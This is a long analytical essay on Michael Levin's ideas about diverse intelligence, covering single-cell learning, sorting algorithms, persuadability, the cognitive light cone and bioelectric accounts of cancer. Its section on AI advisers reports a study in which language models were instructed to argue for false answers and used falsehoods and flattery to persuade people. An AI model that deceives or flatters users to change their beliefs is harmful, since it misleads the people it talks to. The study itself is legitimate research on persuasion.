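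In one set of experiments, *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that swims by beating tiny hairs, got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming down. Some researchers inferred that the cells had learned the way out. A later experimenter tested *Stentor* cells in a tube with the exit at the top. They also swam down more often over repeated trials, even though this took them away from the exit. Something about the tube's orientation had changed their behaviour, so the earlier improvement was weak evidence of learning.

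The psychologist Beatrice Gelber produced a more impressive result in the 1950s. She repeatedly lowered a wire into a dish of *Paramecium* for 15 seconds at a time, and on every third trial she coated it with the bacteria they eat. When she later lowered a clean wire, more cells clung to it than before training. Untrained cells and cells exposed only to clean wires showed no such increase.

These controls rule out the passage of time and familiarity with the wire as explanations, but not an effect of the bacteria. Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, argued that the coated wire left bacteria in the water, which made the cells cling. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* reports that other researchers later reproduced Gelber's main result, but that it disappeared if they stirred the water before the final test. Stirring would have dispersed any leftover bacteria, which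 supports Jensen's explanation, but it might also have disturbed the cells enough to erase a memory.

Gershman and colleagues defended Gelber's work a few months before Loy and colleagues' review appeared. They pointed out that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark, which suggests the cells used light to detect it. Gelber's cells also retained the response for three hours after spaced training but not after training without long gaps. If the amount of bacteria was the same both times, leftover bacteria alone would not easily explain the difference, although spacing could affect how far the bacteria spread and how many the cells ate.

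An unpaired control would help settle the matter. The experimenter could lower a clean wire, remove it, and release bacteria at the same spot minutes later. The control cells would get as much exposure to the wire and bacteria as the trained ones, and the water would contain similar leftovers. If the control cells clung to the wire just as often, Jensen's explanation would be enough. If only the trained cells clung to it, Gelber's case would be much stronger.

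Newer reports also describe associative learning. Gershman and colleagues cite an experiment in which *Paramecium* learned to connect light with an electrical stimulus that attracted it. The Transmitter mentions a 2021 report of associative learning in three species, and Lissek lists conditioning in several species of amoeba. Several independent hints thus suggest that single cells may learn associations, while habituation is well supported.

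### Do sorting algorithms delay gratification?

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for unexpected abilities in a system whose every rule is known. They started with standard programs for putting numbers in order. One of these, bubble sort, goes along a list, swaps any two neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until no swaps are needed. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number, which they call a cell, its own copy of the rule, so that it could compare itself with its neighbours and trade places. They also froze some cells to represent damage.

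The modified programs sorted lists of 100 numbers and left fewer errors than the standard programs when some cells could not move. When cells following different rules shared a list, those with the same rule tended to cluster partway through sorting. Follow-up tests suggested that this happens because one of the rules gets its cells into position faster.

Their most striking claim is that the lists show *delayed gratification*, meaning that they temporarily move away from a goal in order to do better later. They measured progress by *sortedness*, the percentage of numbers that are larger than the one before, with the first number counting automatically. The score is:

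delayed gratification = (later gain in sortedness − temporary loss) ÷ temporary loss

With three frozen cells instead of none, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for the modified bubble sort and from 1.10 to 1.19 for insertion sort. Zhang and colleagues take the increases as evidence that the programs backtrack more when they meet obstacles.

But ordinary bubble sort gets a positive score without any obstacle. Here it sorts four numbers:

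| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, which gives a score of (50 − 25) ÷ 25 = 1. The last column counts every pair of numbers in the wrong order, including pairs that are not next to each other, and it falls at every step. This always happens in bubble sort, because swapping two neighbours in the wrong order corrects that pair and does not change the order of any other pair. Freezing some cells prevents certain swaps but does not change the effect of the remaining swaps.

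Bubble sort can only reduce the number of wrongly ordered pairs, so by this count it never moves away from its goal. Zhang and colleagues contrast their lists with James's iron filings, which can only reduce their distance from the magnet, but bubble sort is more like the filings than this suggests. To get round an obstacle as Romeo does, it would sometimes have to put a correctly ordered pair in the wrong order, which its rule does not allow.

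The increase with frozen cells still needs an explanation. Frozen cells change which swaps happen and in what order, and this could raise the score without any cell detecting an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues stress that the code never checks whether a move has worked. "Delayed gratification" therefore describes how one measure of progress rises and falls as the code runs, and does not show an ability beyond the code's ordinary behaviour. The program keeps nothing from one run to the next, so the lists cannot be trained, and someone who wants the numbers in descending order has to change the code.

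### Is training cheaper than rewiring?

None of these experiments compared the effort of training with that of rewiring for the same change, so any conclusion has to rest on what each method would require. The strongest evidence for training is habituation in slime moulds and *Stentor*. Getting *Physarum* to cross quinine takes a bridge, some food and five days, and the experimenter does not need to know which molecules detect quinine. A genetic approach would require finding those molecules and altering them without harming the cell, which is almost certainly more work. However, this advantage is limited to a modest kind of change, because habituation can make a cell ignore something but cannot teach it a new task.

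If cells can also form associations, an experimenter could train a cell to respond to a harmless signal as it already responds to a useful but toxic drug. Biswas and colleagues suggest this use for associative memory in gene networks. Their results come from simulations, where changing an equation is as easy as applying a stimulus, so they cannot show that training takes less effort than changing the network itself.

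Their method also requires detailed knowledge of the mechanism. They found suitable molecules using a full set of equations for each network, which is far more than a dog trainer knows about a dog. Without the equations, a laboratory would have to search by experiment. A network of ten molecules has 720 ways to assign the three roles (10 × 9 × 8), and if each of the two stimuli can be raised or lowered, there are 2,880 procedures to try. Testing one a day would take almost eight years, although a laboratory could test many cultures at once. The search would cost little per patient if the resulting treatment worked for thousands of people. A treatment would also need drugs that can raise or lower the chosen molecules enough without affecting too many others. Most of the simulated networks kept their memories when the stimulus was only ten times a molecule's usual level, so the doses might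 not have to be as extreme as in the main tests.

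## Does being easier to persuade mean being more capable?

Being easier to persuade does not necessarily mean being more capable. Someone who agrees with every salesman is easy to persuade, but few people would take that as a sign of intelligence. Readers could easily get the opposite impression from Levin and Resnik, who write that the spectrum of persuadability corresponds to the spectrum of intelligence and list openness to persuasion by language and abstract arguments among the characteristics associated with intelligence. Argument is also the tool at the high end of the axis, after rewiring, setpoint changes and training.

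The same list contains a tension between persistence, which makes a system harder to divert, and plasticity, which includes being open to having its goal changed. A capable system therefore has to keep its goals in some circumstances and give them up in others, and knowing that it is "persuadable" isn't enough to tell whether it can do both.

### Four meanings of "persuadable"

"Persuadability" can refer to at least four properties. *Reach* is the most sophisticated kind of influence a system can respond to, which the waypoints on Levin's axis illustrate. *Yielding* is how readily the system gives way. *Discernment* is how closely its response follows the quality of the reasons it receives. *Refusal* is its ability to understand what someone wants and still decline because of its own goals.

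Suppose three people each hear ten sound arguments for changing their minds and ten unsound ones. A person's yielding is the percentage of the twenty arguments they accept, and their discernment is the percentage of sound arguments they accept minus the percentage of unsound ones they accept.

| System | Reach | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Yielding | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
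| Thermostat | Setpoint change | – | – | 100% of settings | – |
| Gullible person | Argument | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 points |
| Careful person | Argument | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 45% | 70 points |
| Stubborn person | Argument | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0 points |

Anyone who can turn the dial can change the thermostat's target, so it yields most, but it has the lowest reach. The gullible person and the careful person have the same reach, because both can follow an argument, but the gullible one yields twice as often. Resistance does not prove good judgement either, since the stubborn person rejects sound arguments as often as unsound ones.

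Refusal is also separate from discernment. An employee may see that his manager's argument is bad and go along with it anyway. A landlord can set a thermostat to reject any target above 25 °C, but it will do so whatever the tenant's reason, whereas a careful neighbour who refuses to turn down her music can reconsider when she hears that there is a sick baby next door. Levin notes that sophisticated minds can also change their own responses through practice and repeated effort. He presents this as the good side of being open to ideas that can do harm, and it means that people can learn to refuse.

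### When low effort means bypassed reasoning

*Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019) describes a related distinction that ethicists make. In the standard version, *rational persuasion* is influence by reasons and arguments, *coercion* is influence by force that leaves the person no choice, and *manipulation* is everything in between. Jacobs finds the middle category too broad and reserves "manipulation" for hidden influence that prevents people from becoming aware of it. On her account, persuasion can also use emotion, peer pressure or default options if the person knows about the influence and how it works, keeps her other options, and benefits by her own standards. One of her examples is a pill bottle whose cap flashes orange when a dose is due, which influences the person openly but without argument.

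Influence that avoids reasoning can take very little effort. Suppose a shop wants 1,000 customers to add a donation to their bills. Explaining the cause to each for five minutes would take about 83 hours, while a programmer might need only a minute to tick the donation box in advance on the online form. If most customers don't notice the box, the shop gets its donations because they never considered the question. The box then produces far more donations per unit of effort than the explanation would, without using the customers' ability to weigh reasons.

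Threats can also take little effort. "Your money or your life" is short and works on most people who understand it. It would not work on a clock, because the victim has to know the language, imagine the consequences and work out what to do. Coercion can therefore depend on sophisticated abilities, and giving in may be the most sensible response. The order of tools on the axis does not match ethical categories such as coercion.

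People's circumstances can also make them easier to persuade. A bereavement, for example, might do this without making someone more intelligent. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) lists childhood, loneliness, some mental health conditions and social deprivation among the things that can make people more susceptible.

Manipulation can require a lot of knowledge, however. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, starts with a cafeteria owner who puts the salad in front of the dessert so that more people choose the salad. This arrangement affects only some customers, but a website, unlike the cafeteria, can rearrange itself for each visitor according to that person's habits and biases. Doing so takes a great deal of data about how each person makes decisions, but no knowledge of neurons. The manipulator treats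 a person's biases much as a repairer treats the parts of a clock, as mechanisms that produce a predictable result when triggered.

Levin's vocabulary covers both persuasion and manipulation. Tufts University's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for his laboratory, defines *bioprompting* as the use of simple signals to exploit the abilities of a living system. For example, a wasp embryo gets leaf cells to build a gall, a complex growth quite unlike a normal leaf. Leaf cells presumably have no reasoning to bypass, so there is no need to ask whether the wasp has persuaded or manipulated them. The difference matters with people, but measuring how much effort it takes to influence them does not reveal it.

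### Careful thinkers and AI advisers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that people who are more inclined to think things through are harder to persuade. This is the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability simply made people more yielding. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a *language model*, a program trained on text to produce replies. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, whether true or false.

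The first three experiments had 671 participants, all psychology undergraduates at one American university. They also completed a ten-part questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, one part of which measured *need for cognition*, the tendency to engage in effortful thinking. Across the three experiments combined, the adviser's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition.

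This effect is small compared with that of an adviser's track record. In the third experiment, participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the adviser 67% of the time if it had been right four times, and 21% of the time if it had been wrong four times. The statistical support is also modest. The questionnaire had ten parts, and testing all ten makes a chance result more likely. After correction for this, need for cognition still predicted changes in confidence (p = 0.009) but narrowly missed the usual threshold for changes of answer (p = 0.054).

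The questionnaire's total score did no better, with only a weak and inconsistent relationship to persuasion within each experiment. It predicted persuasion reliably only when the researchers combined the data, again at 3.9 points per standard deviation, and need for cognition accounted for most of that. If people have a general tendency to be persuadable, it was hard to measure even among similar students answering similar questions. One possible reason, given in the review of earlier research in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), is that the same person may easily give up a weakly held opinion but defend one tied to their identity.

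Effortful thinking seemed to protect people from persuasion, but knowledge did not. Jones and colleagues found that participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject gave more accurate answers but were no harder to talk out of them.

The experiments also give a rough measure of discernment. When the models argued for a false answer, 94% of the conversations contained false statements, compared with 7% when they argued for a true one. A discerning participant should have changed her mind more often for the true answers. The advantage of arguing for the truth was about one percentage point among people who began 50% confident, and about 17 points among those who began 90% confident. Higher initial confidence made people who were right much harder to persuade, but made little difference to people who were wrong. Discussion seems to have been necessary for the truth to have an advantage,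 since false hints worked about as well as true ones when participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint giving an answer.

Earlier research suggests why greater capability could make someone either easier or harder to persuade. *The Intelligent Attitude* reports findings that people who were better at attending to and understanding information were more open to persuasion, while those who were better at evaluating it were less so. A listener who cannot follow an argument will not be persuaded by it, whether it is good or bad. If she can follow arguments, both good and bad ones can persuade her, but being able to evaluate them lets her reject the bad ones.

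None of this refutes a ranking of clocks, pigeons and people, because a pattern within one group can run opposite to the pattern between groups. Larger mammal species generally outlive smaller ones, yet among dogs the large breeds tend to die younger. Similarly, careful people could be harder to persuade than careless ones, even though only a fairly capable system can respond to argument at all. Every participant in these experiments could respond to argument, so the results concern yielding and discernment among systems with similar reach.

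### How language models respond to argument

Levin wrote in 2022 that modern machines increasingly fall towards the high end of the persuadability axis. Language models are an obvious candidate, since a user can change what one does by typing a sentence. Whether they belong beside people on it depends partly on whether they respond to the quality of an argument or just to pressure.

The models that acted as advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments sometimes abandoned the answer they were told to defend. They did so in 8.0% of conversations when that answer was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. Models defending a false answer abandoned it more often with people who had started out disagreeing (11.0% of conversations) than with people who had started out agreeing (2.6%).

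Part of this apparent discernment cannot be a response to the participants' arguments. About a fifth of the concessions came in the adviser's first message, and in 14 of the 119 cases the model corrected someone who already shared the false answer. Almost half came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The starter reaches half its day-ten size on day nine, but the models had to argue for day five. A model that can work this out may abandon the false answer whatever the participant says.

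A direct test would begin with questions that a model gets wrong. Users would propose the correct answer with a sound argument, a flawed argument or no argument. If the model changed its answer equally often in all three cases, it would be responding to the proposal or the pressure, whereas changing more often for the sound argument would show that it was following the reasoning. The test would also need questions that the model gets right, with users proposing a wrong answer, to measure how often it gives up a correct one.

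Models also differ greatly in how easily they are persuaded. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) had some models try to change the beliefs of others, and scored the change on a scale where zero means none. Some models scored only 0.03 to 0.05 no matter which model was trying to persuade them. When models faced their own arguments, the version of Qwen 1.5 with about 7 billion parameters scored 0.14, and the version with 14 billion scored 0.01. The larger version is generally more capable, so in this case the more capable model changed its beliefs less. One pair is too few to establish a trend, and a low score doesn't show whether a model evaluated an argument and rejected it or simply ignored it.

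A change in what a model says does not always carry over into what it does. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Persuasive conversations unrelated to the task measurably affected how the agents later carried it out. But the agents whose stated opinions shifted most easily were not reliably the ones whose behaviour changed most. How easily a model yields should therefore be measured separately in what it says and what it does.

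How easily a system is persuaded also depends on who is doing the persuading. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced GPT-4.5 with the newer GPT-5, which conceded in none of 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped some of the questions that produced the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of conversations on the remaining questions when defending a falsehood. They suggest that GPT-5 may be better at following instructions. When they told it to defend a false answer, it made false statements in 96% of conversations. It would be a mistake to call this behaviour refusal, because GPT-5 was complying with the researchers when it resisted the participants.

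### Ranking kinds of influence

The best defence of the axis is that it is meant to organise systems by the kind of intervention that works best for predicting and controlling them, as the Tufts page says, and not by how compliant they are. On this view, people are at the high end because reasons can change what they do, even if a particular person rejects most of the reasons she hears. Similarly, a bank vault with a combination lock is much harder to open than a cardboard box, but information alone (the right number) can open the vault, while the box needs scissors.

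On this reading, reach is evidence of capability because, to respond to an argument as an argument, a system has to represent what it means, connect it with other things it knows and adjust its plans. Yielding is not evidence of capability, since a weak restoring force makes something easier to push without making it more capable.

The defence works only if "optimal" does not mean "requiring the least effort". Tufts University describes a system's level of cognition both as the highest level that it is helpful to attribute to the system and as the level of the most efficient model of it. These can differ. Jones and colleagues found that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high in conversations where the AI adviser flattered the participant, after allowing for its other tactics. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. But if it did, and compliments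 changed someone's mind with less effort than reasons, ranking her by the most efficient tool would move her towards the dog that works for treats, even though she could still follow an argument.

Ranking systems by the highest kind of influence that works on them at all avoids this result. But the ranking then no longer implies that effort falls towards the high end, so that claim needs separate evidence.

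### Persuasion in both directions

Levin's 2022 account of the axis is mainly about what an investigator can do to a system. In his 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that people who deal with highly capable beings should be open to persuasion themselves. He called this relationship "mutual vulnerable knowing", a phrase he borrowed from Richard Watson. He included dogs and other animals, and possibly even cells, and said that the influence need not be purely intellectual. For example, a dog may get its owner into the habit of getting up at six every morning.

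Mutual influence alone does not place systems at the high end of the axis. In 1665 the physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same support fell into step, with their pendulums swinging in opposite directions. Each clock had altered the other's timing through tiny movements of the support, and clocks are Levin's example of the lowest class. People seem distinctive in that they can change each other's beliefs and goals by giving reasons, and can also refuse to be persuaded.

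Being open to persuasion can also make someone more persuasive. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* describes research in which people who acknowledged that a partner had persuaded them became more likely to persuade that partner in turn, while people who acknowledged resisting their partner met with resistance. Polite phrases alone may not make someone more persuasive. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, advisers that acknowledged the participant's point of view while arguing against it succeeded less often, although this link disappeared after controlling for their other tactics. Pretending to be open in order to lower someone's guard would be manipulation in Jacobs's sense.

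Influence between people and machines, or between two machines, can be very one-sided. GPT-5 never conceded, while participants ended up agreeing with the answer it was defending in 83% of conversations. Human advisers conceded in 6.4% of their conversations, and participants ended up agreeing with them in 65%. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* likewise found that two models hardly ever influenced each other equally. To find out whether persuasion runs both ways, an experimenter has to record both parties' beliefs before and after the exchange.

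Return on effort is hard to measure when persuasion runs both ways, because the ratio assumes that the influencer knows in advance what change she wants. Suppose a surgeon spends an hour trying to persuade a patient to have an operation, and the patient convinces her that, at his age and with his priorities, he is better off without it. Her effort achieved nothing toward her original aim, but by the aim she holds at the end of the hour, the patient never needed to change his mind.

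## How does the cognitive light cone compare goals?

A system's place on the axis of persuadability depends partly on who is trying to influence it and what change they want. Levin's other main comparison, proposed in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), is based on how far a system's own goals extend in space and time, whatever the system is made of. He calls the boundary of the region those goals cover the *cognitive light cone*. A bacterium may move towards sugar a fraction of a millimetre away, while a person may spend a career trying to stabilise food prices around the world.

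### Space, time and the borrowing from relativity

Levin's diagram has time on the vertical axis, with the past below the present and the future above it. The horizontal axis represents all three dimensions of space. The system is at the centre, and an outline encloses the events that the system can measure and try to affect. Memory extends the outline downwards, foresight extends it upwards, and the ability to act at a distance widens it.

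The name "light cone" comes from relativity. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only the places that light from it could reach in time. On a diagram of space and time, these places form a cone that widens into the future. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from Earth to the Sun, for example, so nothing we do now can affect the Sun sooner than that. Levin's boundary loosely resembles this cone because it separates what a system can deal with from what it cannot. But every event has the same kind of light cone, which widens without end, whereas cognitive boundaries differ between systems and are limited in space and time. Levin suggests that the speed at which information crosses a system's body might correspond to the speed of light, and leaves the parallel for later work.

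The diagram would be much less useful if it plotted the range of the senses. On a dark night a person can see the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, but nobody can affect it. Sensing still matters, because a system can't correct an error it can't detect. The detection can be indirect, though. An economist can work on world food prices by reading reports, without seeing most of the food.

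### Placing a bacterium, a dog and a human

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. Antikythera's *Survival* describes research from the 1970s by the biophysicist Howard Berg and colleagues, who found that bacteria tumble less often when the concentration of food is rising and more often when it is falling. On average, this carries them towards the food. It requires a short memory, because the cell has to compare the present concentration with an earlier one. An experimenter can find the lower boundary of the cell's cone by briefly raising the concentration everywhere at once and timing how long this affects the tumbling. The effect lasts a few seconds. A cell that swims 25 micrometres a second covers a tenth of a millimetre in four seconds, which gives a rough width for the cone.

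Other estimates differ widely. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) puts the goals of single cells at a scale of microns and minutes, but their influence on their surroundings at a few millimetres and milliseconds. Goals and influence are different quantities, so anyone drawing the diagram has to decide which one to plot.

Levin credits dogs with a good memory but little foresight. He thinks nobody could interest a dog in events a few miles away or two weeks ahead. If a lost dog made its way home across several miles, that would be evidence against the limit on distance, as long as the dog was heading for home and not just following a scent. To test the limit on time, an experimenter could teach a dog that leaving a toy in a certain box earns it food later, then lengthen the delay until the dog stops leaving the toy there. She would also need a comparison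 group of dogs that never got food for this, in case dogs simply like putting toys in boxes. If the dog failed, the reason might still be the training method rather than a lack of foresight.

For humans, Levin suggests a memory of about a hundred years, foresight of decades and a spatial reach that sometimes covers the planet. People can also pursue goals that they will not live to see achieved. Saying that they have such a goal is weak evidence, since anyone can claim to care about the year 2200. Giving something up for the goal and changing plans when something goes wrong would be stronger evidence. For example, someone who wants to preserve seeds for future centuries might pay for a seed bank, learn that it has flooded and help to move the seeds.

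### Three definitions and one campaigner

Levin and his co-authors have defined the cone in several ways. In 2022, Levin based it on the goals a system can represent and work towards. In 2025, Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, based it on the goal state a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles in its surroundings and disturbances to its own parts. In 2026, Pezzulo and Levin based it on the largest goal state a system can pursue.

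These definitions can give the same person cones of very different sizes. Suppose Maria campaigns to end malaria worldwide within 75 years. She also plants oaks in a wood two kilometres from her home and wants the wood to last for 300 years. She can't ensure either project succeeds, but she can reliably look after the young trees for the next ten years.

| Definition | Goals that set the boundary | Distance | Time ahead |
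|---|---|---|---|
| Goals she can represent and work towards (2022) | Malaria campaign and oak wood | 20,000 km | 300 years |
| Goal she can reliably achieve (2025) | Care of the young oaks | 2 km | 10 years |
| Largest goal she can pursue (2026) | Malaria campaign | 20,000 km | 75 years |

In the first row, the width comes from one of Maria's goals and the height from another. No single goal of hers extends both 20,000 kilometres and 300 years. The last row depends on the malaria campaign being larger than the wood. That is true if we multiply distance by time, but the wood is larger if we compare only time.

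Requiring success makes an even bigger difference. Under the 2022 definition, a man who chants every morning to stop the Sun from dying in five billion years has an enormous cone, as long as he sincerely regards the chanting as work towards his goal. The 2025 definition excludes his goal, but also the much more sensible campaign against malaria. This definition is easier to test on cells than on people, because a laboratory can injure a thousand similar tissues and count how many recover, while Maria gets only one attempt at her campaign.

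### How connected cells could pursue larger goals

Levin's account of how goals grow starts with a single cell that keeps quantities such as its acidity near their setpoints. He uses *stress* to mean the difference between a system's current conditions and its optimal ones. An isolated cell can detect only its own stress, so it cannot notice an error at a larger scale. Suppose a growing organ should have 1,000 cells but has only 800. Each cell may be healthy and have no error of its own to correct, even though the organ is 200 cells short.

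Gap junctions could make such errors detectable by passing signals from cell to cell, so that a cell deep inside a tissue receives some information about events at the tissue's edge. The signals do not indicate where they came from, so a cell may respond to its neighbour's stress as if it were its own. If stress spread from the edge of a wound, for example, healthy cells farther away might keep dividing or moving until the wound closed and the stress subsided. The group would be correcting an error that most of its members did not have. Levin adds that the sharing has to be selective, because cells that shared everything would all end up in the same state and could not specialise.

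Joining together could also extend goals in time. A human body maintains its organs for decades, although many of the cells doing this live for only days or weeks. A group of cells can have a memory that no individual cell has. Levin gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Skin cells on its paws touch the lever and cells in its gut receive the food, but no single cell experiences both.

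The flatworms that grew two heads after exposure to octanol fit this account, since the drug blocks gap junctions and it changed the whole body plan. However, this result does not show that the cells were sharing stress.

### An evolutionary simulation

In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) used a computer model to test whether evolution could produce this kind of cooperation. The task was the French flag problem, a classic puzzle in developmental biology in which a sheet of identical cells has to form a blue, a white and a red stripe. A cell was red if it contained up to 5 units of a signalling molecule, white if it contained 5 to 10 and blue if it contained more than 10. Cells could pass this molecule through gap junctions. They could also send a "stress" molecule, or another that reduced stress. Neither had any built-in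 effect on a cell's colour, so any use for them had to evolve.

All the cells in a tissue ran copies of the same small neural network. Each cell lost 0.8 units of energy per step and died if it ran out. It gained more energy the closer its stripe came to the correct pattern, so its survival depended on the other cells. The program evolved a population of 350 tissues for 250 generations, favouring those with the most cells in the correct state over 100 steps of development.

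The tissue the team studied most closely matched an average of 94.4% of the target pattern over 20 runs. When the researchers turned two columns of its red stripe white at step 110, the tissue repaired the stripe within ten steps, although no run during evolution had gone past step 100. It could not recover when they turned the whole red stripe white. Blocking the stress signal throughout development reduced the average match to 67.3%.

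The team had picked this tissue because it used stress in the most biologically realistic way, and it was the only one of ten successful tissues that needed the signal. The ten averaged 93% with stress and 91.5% without it, and three did better without it. Stress may be more useful when conditions change. When the researchers switched to a new target pattern partway through development, the tissue that relied on stress scored 89.2%, while the other nine averaged 73%. But only one tissue relied on stress, so something else about it could explain the difference.

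A more serious limitation is how much information the designers gave the cells. Each neural network received the size of the cell's group and how far that size was from the target for a stripe. The energy supply also depended on the state of the whole stripe. Selection produced cells that served a goal much larger than themselves, but the program measured progress towards that goal for them. Real cells would have to measure it through their own signals, and Levin's account most needs to explain how they could.

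In the model, tissues sometimes started to remodel themselves long after they had settled down, so the team looked for the same delay in cut flatworms that a drug had left headless. Of 181 worms, 22% changed shape more than four weeks after the cut, and most of those regained a normal head. Some began growing a head as late as 18 weeks after the cut. The experimenters did not alter stress signals or gap junctions in these worms, so the delay could have another cause. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* describes a later model of the same idea and leaves tests in living tissue to future work.

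### Cancer as a shrinking of goals

If shared signals enlarge a cell's goals, losing those signals should shrink them, which is how Levin explains cancer. A normal liver cell helps maintain a much larger organ for decades. He argues that a cancer cell has become isolated from the shared signals, so it treats the rest of the body as its environment. It multiplies, moves to wherever conditions suit it and may kill its host, and therefore itself, within a year. In Levin's view, it is no more selfish than a normal cell, but its "self" is smaller because it no longer includes the surrounding tissue.

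This account predicts that disrupting communication can cause cancer without genetic damage, and that restoring it can suppress a tumour despite such damage. Experiments on tadpoles provide some support for both predictions. When researchers depolarise a group of *instructor cells*, pigment cells elsewhere in the body multiply, grow long branches and invade other tissues, much as in melanoma. The change requires no mutation, and *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models* describes it as all-or-none, affecting some animals and leaving others normal.

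Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tested whether hyperpolarising cells could suppress tumour-like growths in frog embryos. They injected the embryos with RNA for one of three cancer-causing genes, which can produce such growths in up to half of the animals. They then hyperpolarised cells, either by adding an ion channel far from the injected gene or by raising chloride in the water. The number of embryos with growths fell by 29.4% for the gene *Gli1* and by 37.5% for *KRAS*. For *Xrel3*, the paper gives both 34.9% and 39.4%. If 50 out of 100 embryos would otherwise have had growths, these reductions would leave between 30 and 35 with them. The treatment therefore helped only a minority of the embryos at risk, but it prevented growths even though the cancer-causing protein was still present.

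Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, used light to control voltage more precisely. They put light-sensitive proteins into the cells that carried *KRAS* and switched the proteins on for 24 hours. One protein reduced the number of embryos with growths by 32%, and another reduced it by 31%. In a separate test, they used light after the growths had formed, and it caused growths to return to normal in 31% more embryos.

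These results show that voltage affects the growths, but the reason may be unrelated to the size of a cell's goals. Chernet and Levin traced the long-distance effect to butyrate, a chemical that bacteria in the tadpole appear to produce. In their model, voltage changes how butyrate moves across cell membranes, and butyrate inhibits an enzyme that helps the tumour grow. A growth could shrink this way without any cell regaining a larger goal. An experimenter could test for the goal by injuring the tissue after treatment. If former tumour cells helped rebuild parts they did not need for their own survival, that would be much better evidence for Levin's account.

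Another experiment from Levin's laboratory is harder to reconcile with the idea that isolation causes cancer. In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (2015), Chernet, Fields and Levin found that blocking gap junctions made tumours less common. Incidence fell by 6.6% when they blocked junctions on the same side of the embryo as the cancer-causing gene, by 5.8% when they blocked them throughout, and by 15.8% when they blocked them only on the opposite side. Adding junctions on the opposite side or throughout the embryo raised incidence by 6.4% to 11.4%. Dye also passed from the tumour into healthy tissue in all five tadpoles they tested, so these tumours were not cut off from the body.

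The same paper also cites contrary evidence, in which mice lacking one gap-junction protein developed 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours. The effect may depend on which signals pass through the junctions and where. That would fit Levin's general idea that cells coordinate through signals, but the account would then need to predict which connections protect against cancer and which promote it.

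### What the frog experiments leave open about human cancer

Human cancer cells often have unusual voltages too. Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer*, reviewed 26 studies selected from 358 records and found that they consistently linked depolarisation with features of cancer such as rapid division and invasion. The reported voltages vary. Desoyer and colleagues list about −40 millivolts for two lines of breast cancer cells and −70 for healthy breast cells, while *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives −13 for cancer cells from patients and −60 for healthy ones. Healthy cells also depolarise at certain stages of division, so part of the difference between cancerous and healthy cells may reflect how often cancer cells divide. Desoyer and colleagues want researchers to standardise their measurements before doctors use voltage to guide treatment.

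The tadpole growths came from RNA injected into an embryo a few hours old, whereas most human tumours develop in adult tissue as mutations accumulate over years. Some of the tools would also need changing. One light-sensitive channel hyperpolarised tadpole cells because the surrounding water contained very little sodium, but opening the same kind of channel depolarises mammalian neurons, which are surrounded by much saltier fluid.

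### A controller with a vast goal

Even if the account of cancer is right, the size of a system's goals may be a poor guide to its cognition in general. Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the ground, and relativity makes their clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day if uncorrected. A simple controller could receive the time from each satellite, compare it with a reference clock and send back a correction. Like a thermostat, it would have a setpoint and work against disturbances, so it would have a goal. That goal would cover a region more than 50,000 kilometres across, far larger than anything a dog tries to control.

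One could object that the controller's goal has hardly any extent in time, because the controller reacts only to the present error. An engineer could change that by adding a line of code that multiplies 38 microseconds by the number of days ahead. The controller would then predict a gain of about 139 milliseconds over ten years and could schedule its corrections accordingly. Its cone would extend farther than the dog's into both space and the future, even though it only subtracts and multiplies. A supporter of TAME cannot dismiss this goal on the grounds that engineers chose it, because the framework does not favor goals from any particular origin.

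The 2025 definition would exclude a controller that stopped working when its only antenna broke, but engineers could solve that by fitting a spare. The controller would still only be able to adjust clocks. A dog that finds the kitchen door shut may scratch at it, whine for its owner or go round through the garden. By James's standard of reaching a fixed end by varying means, the dog is much more intelligent, although its goals are far smaller. The extent of a system's goals therefore can't be used to rank its cognition without some measure of flexibility.

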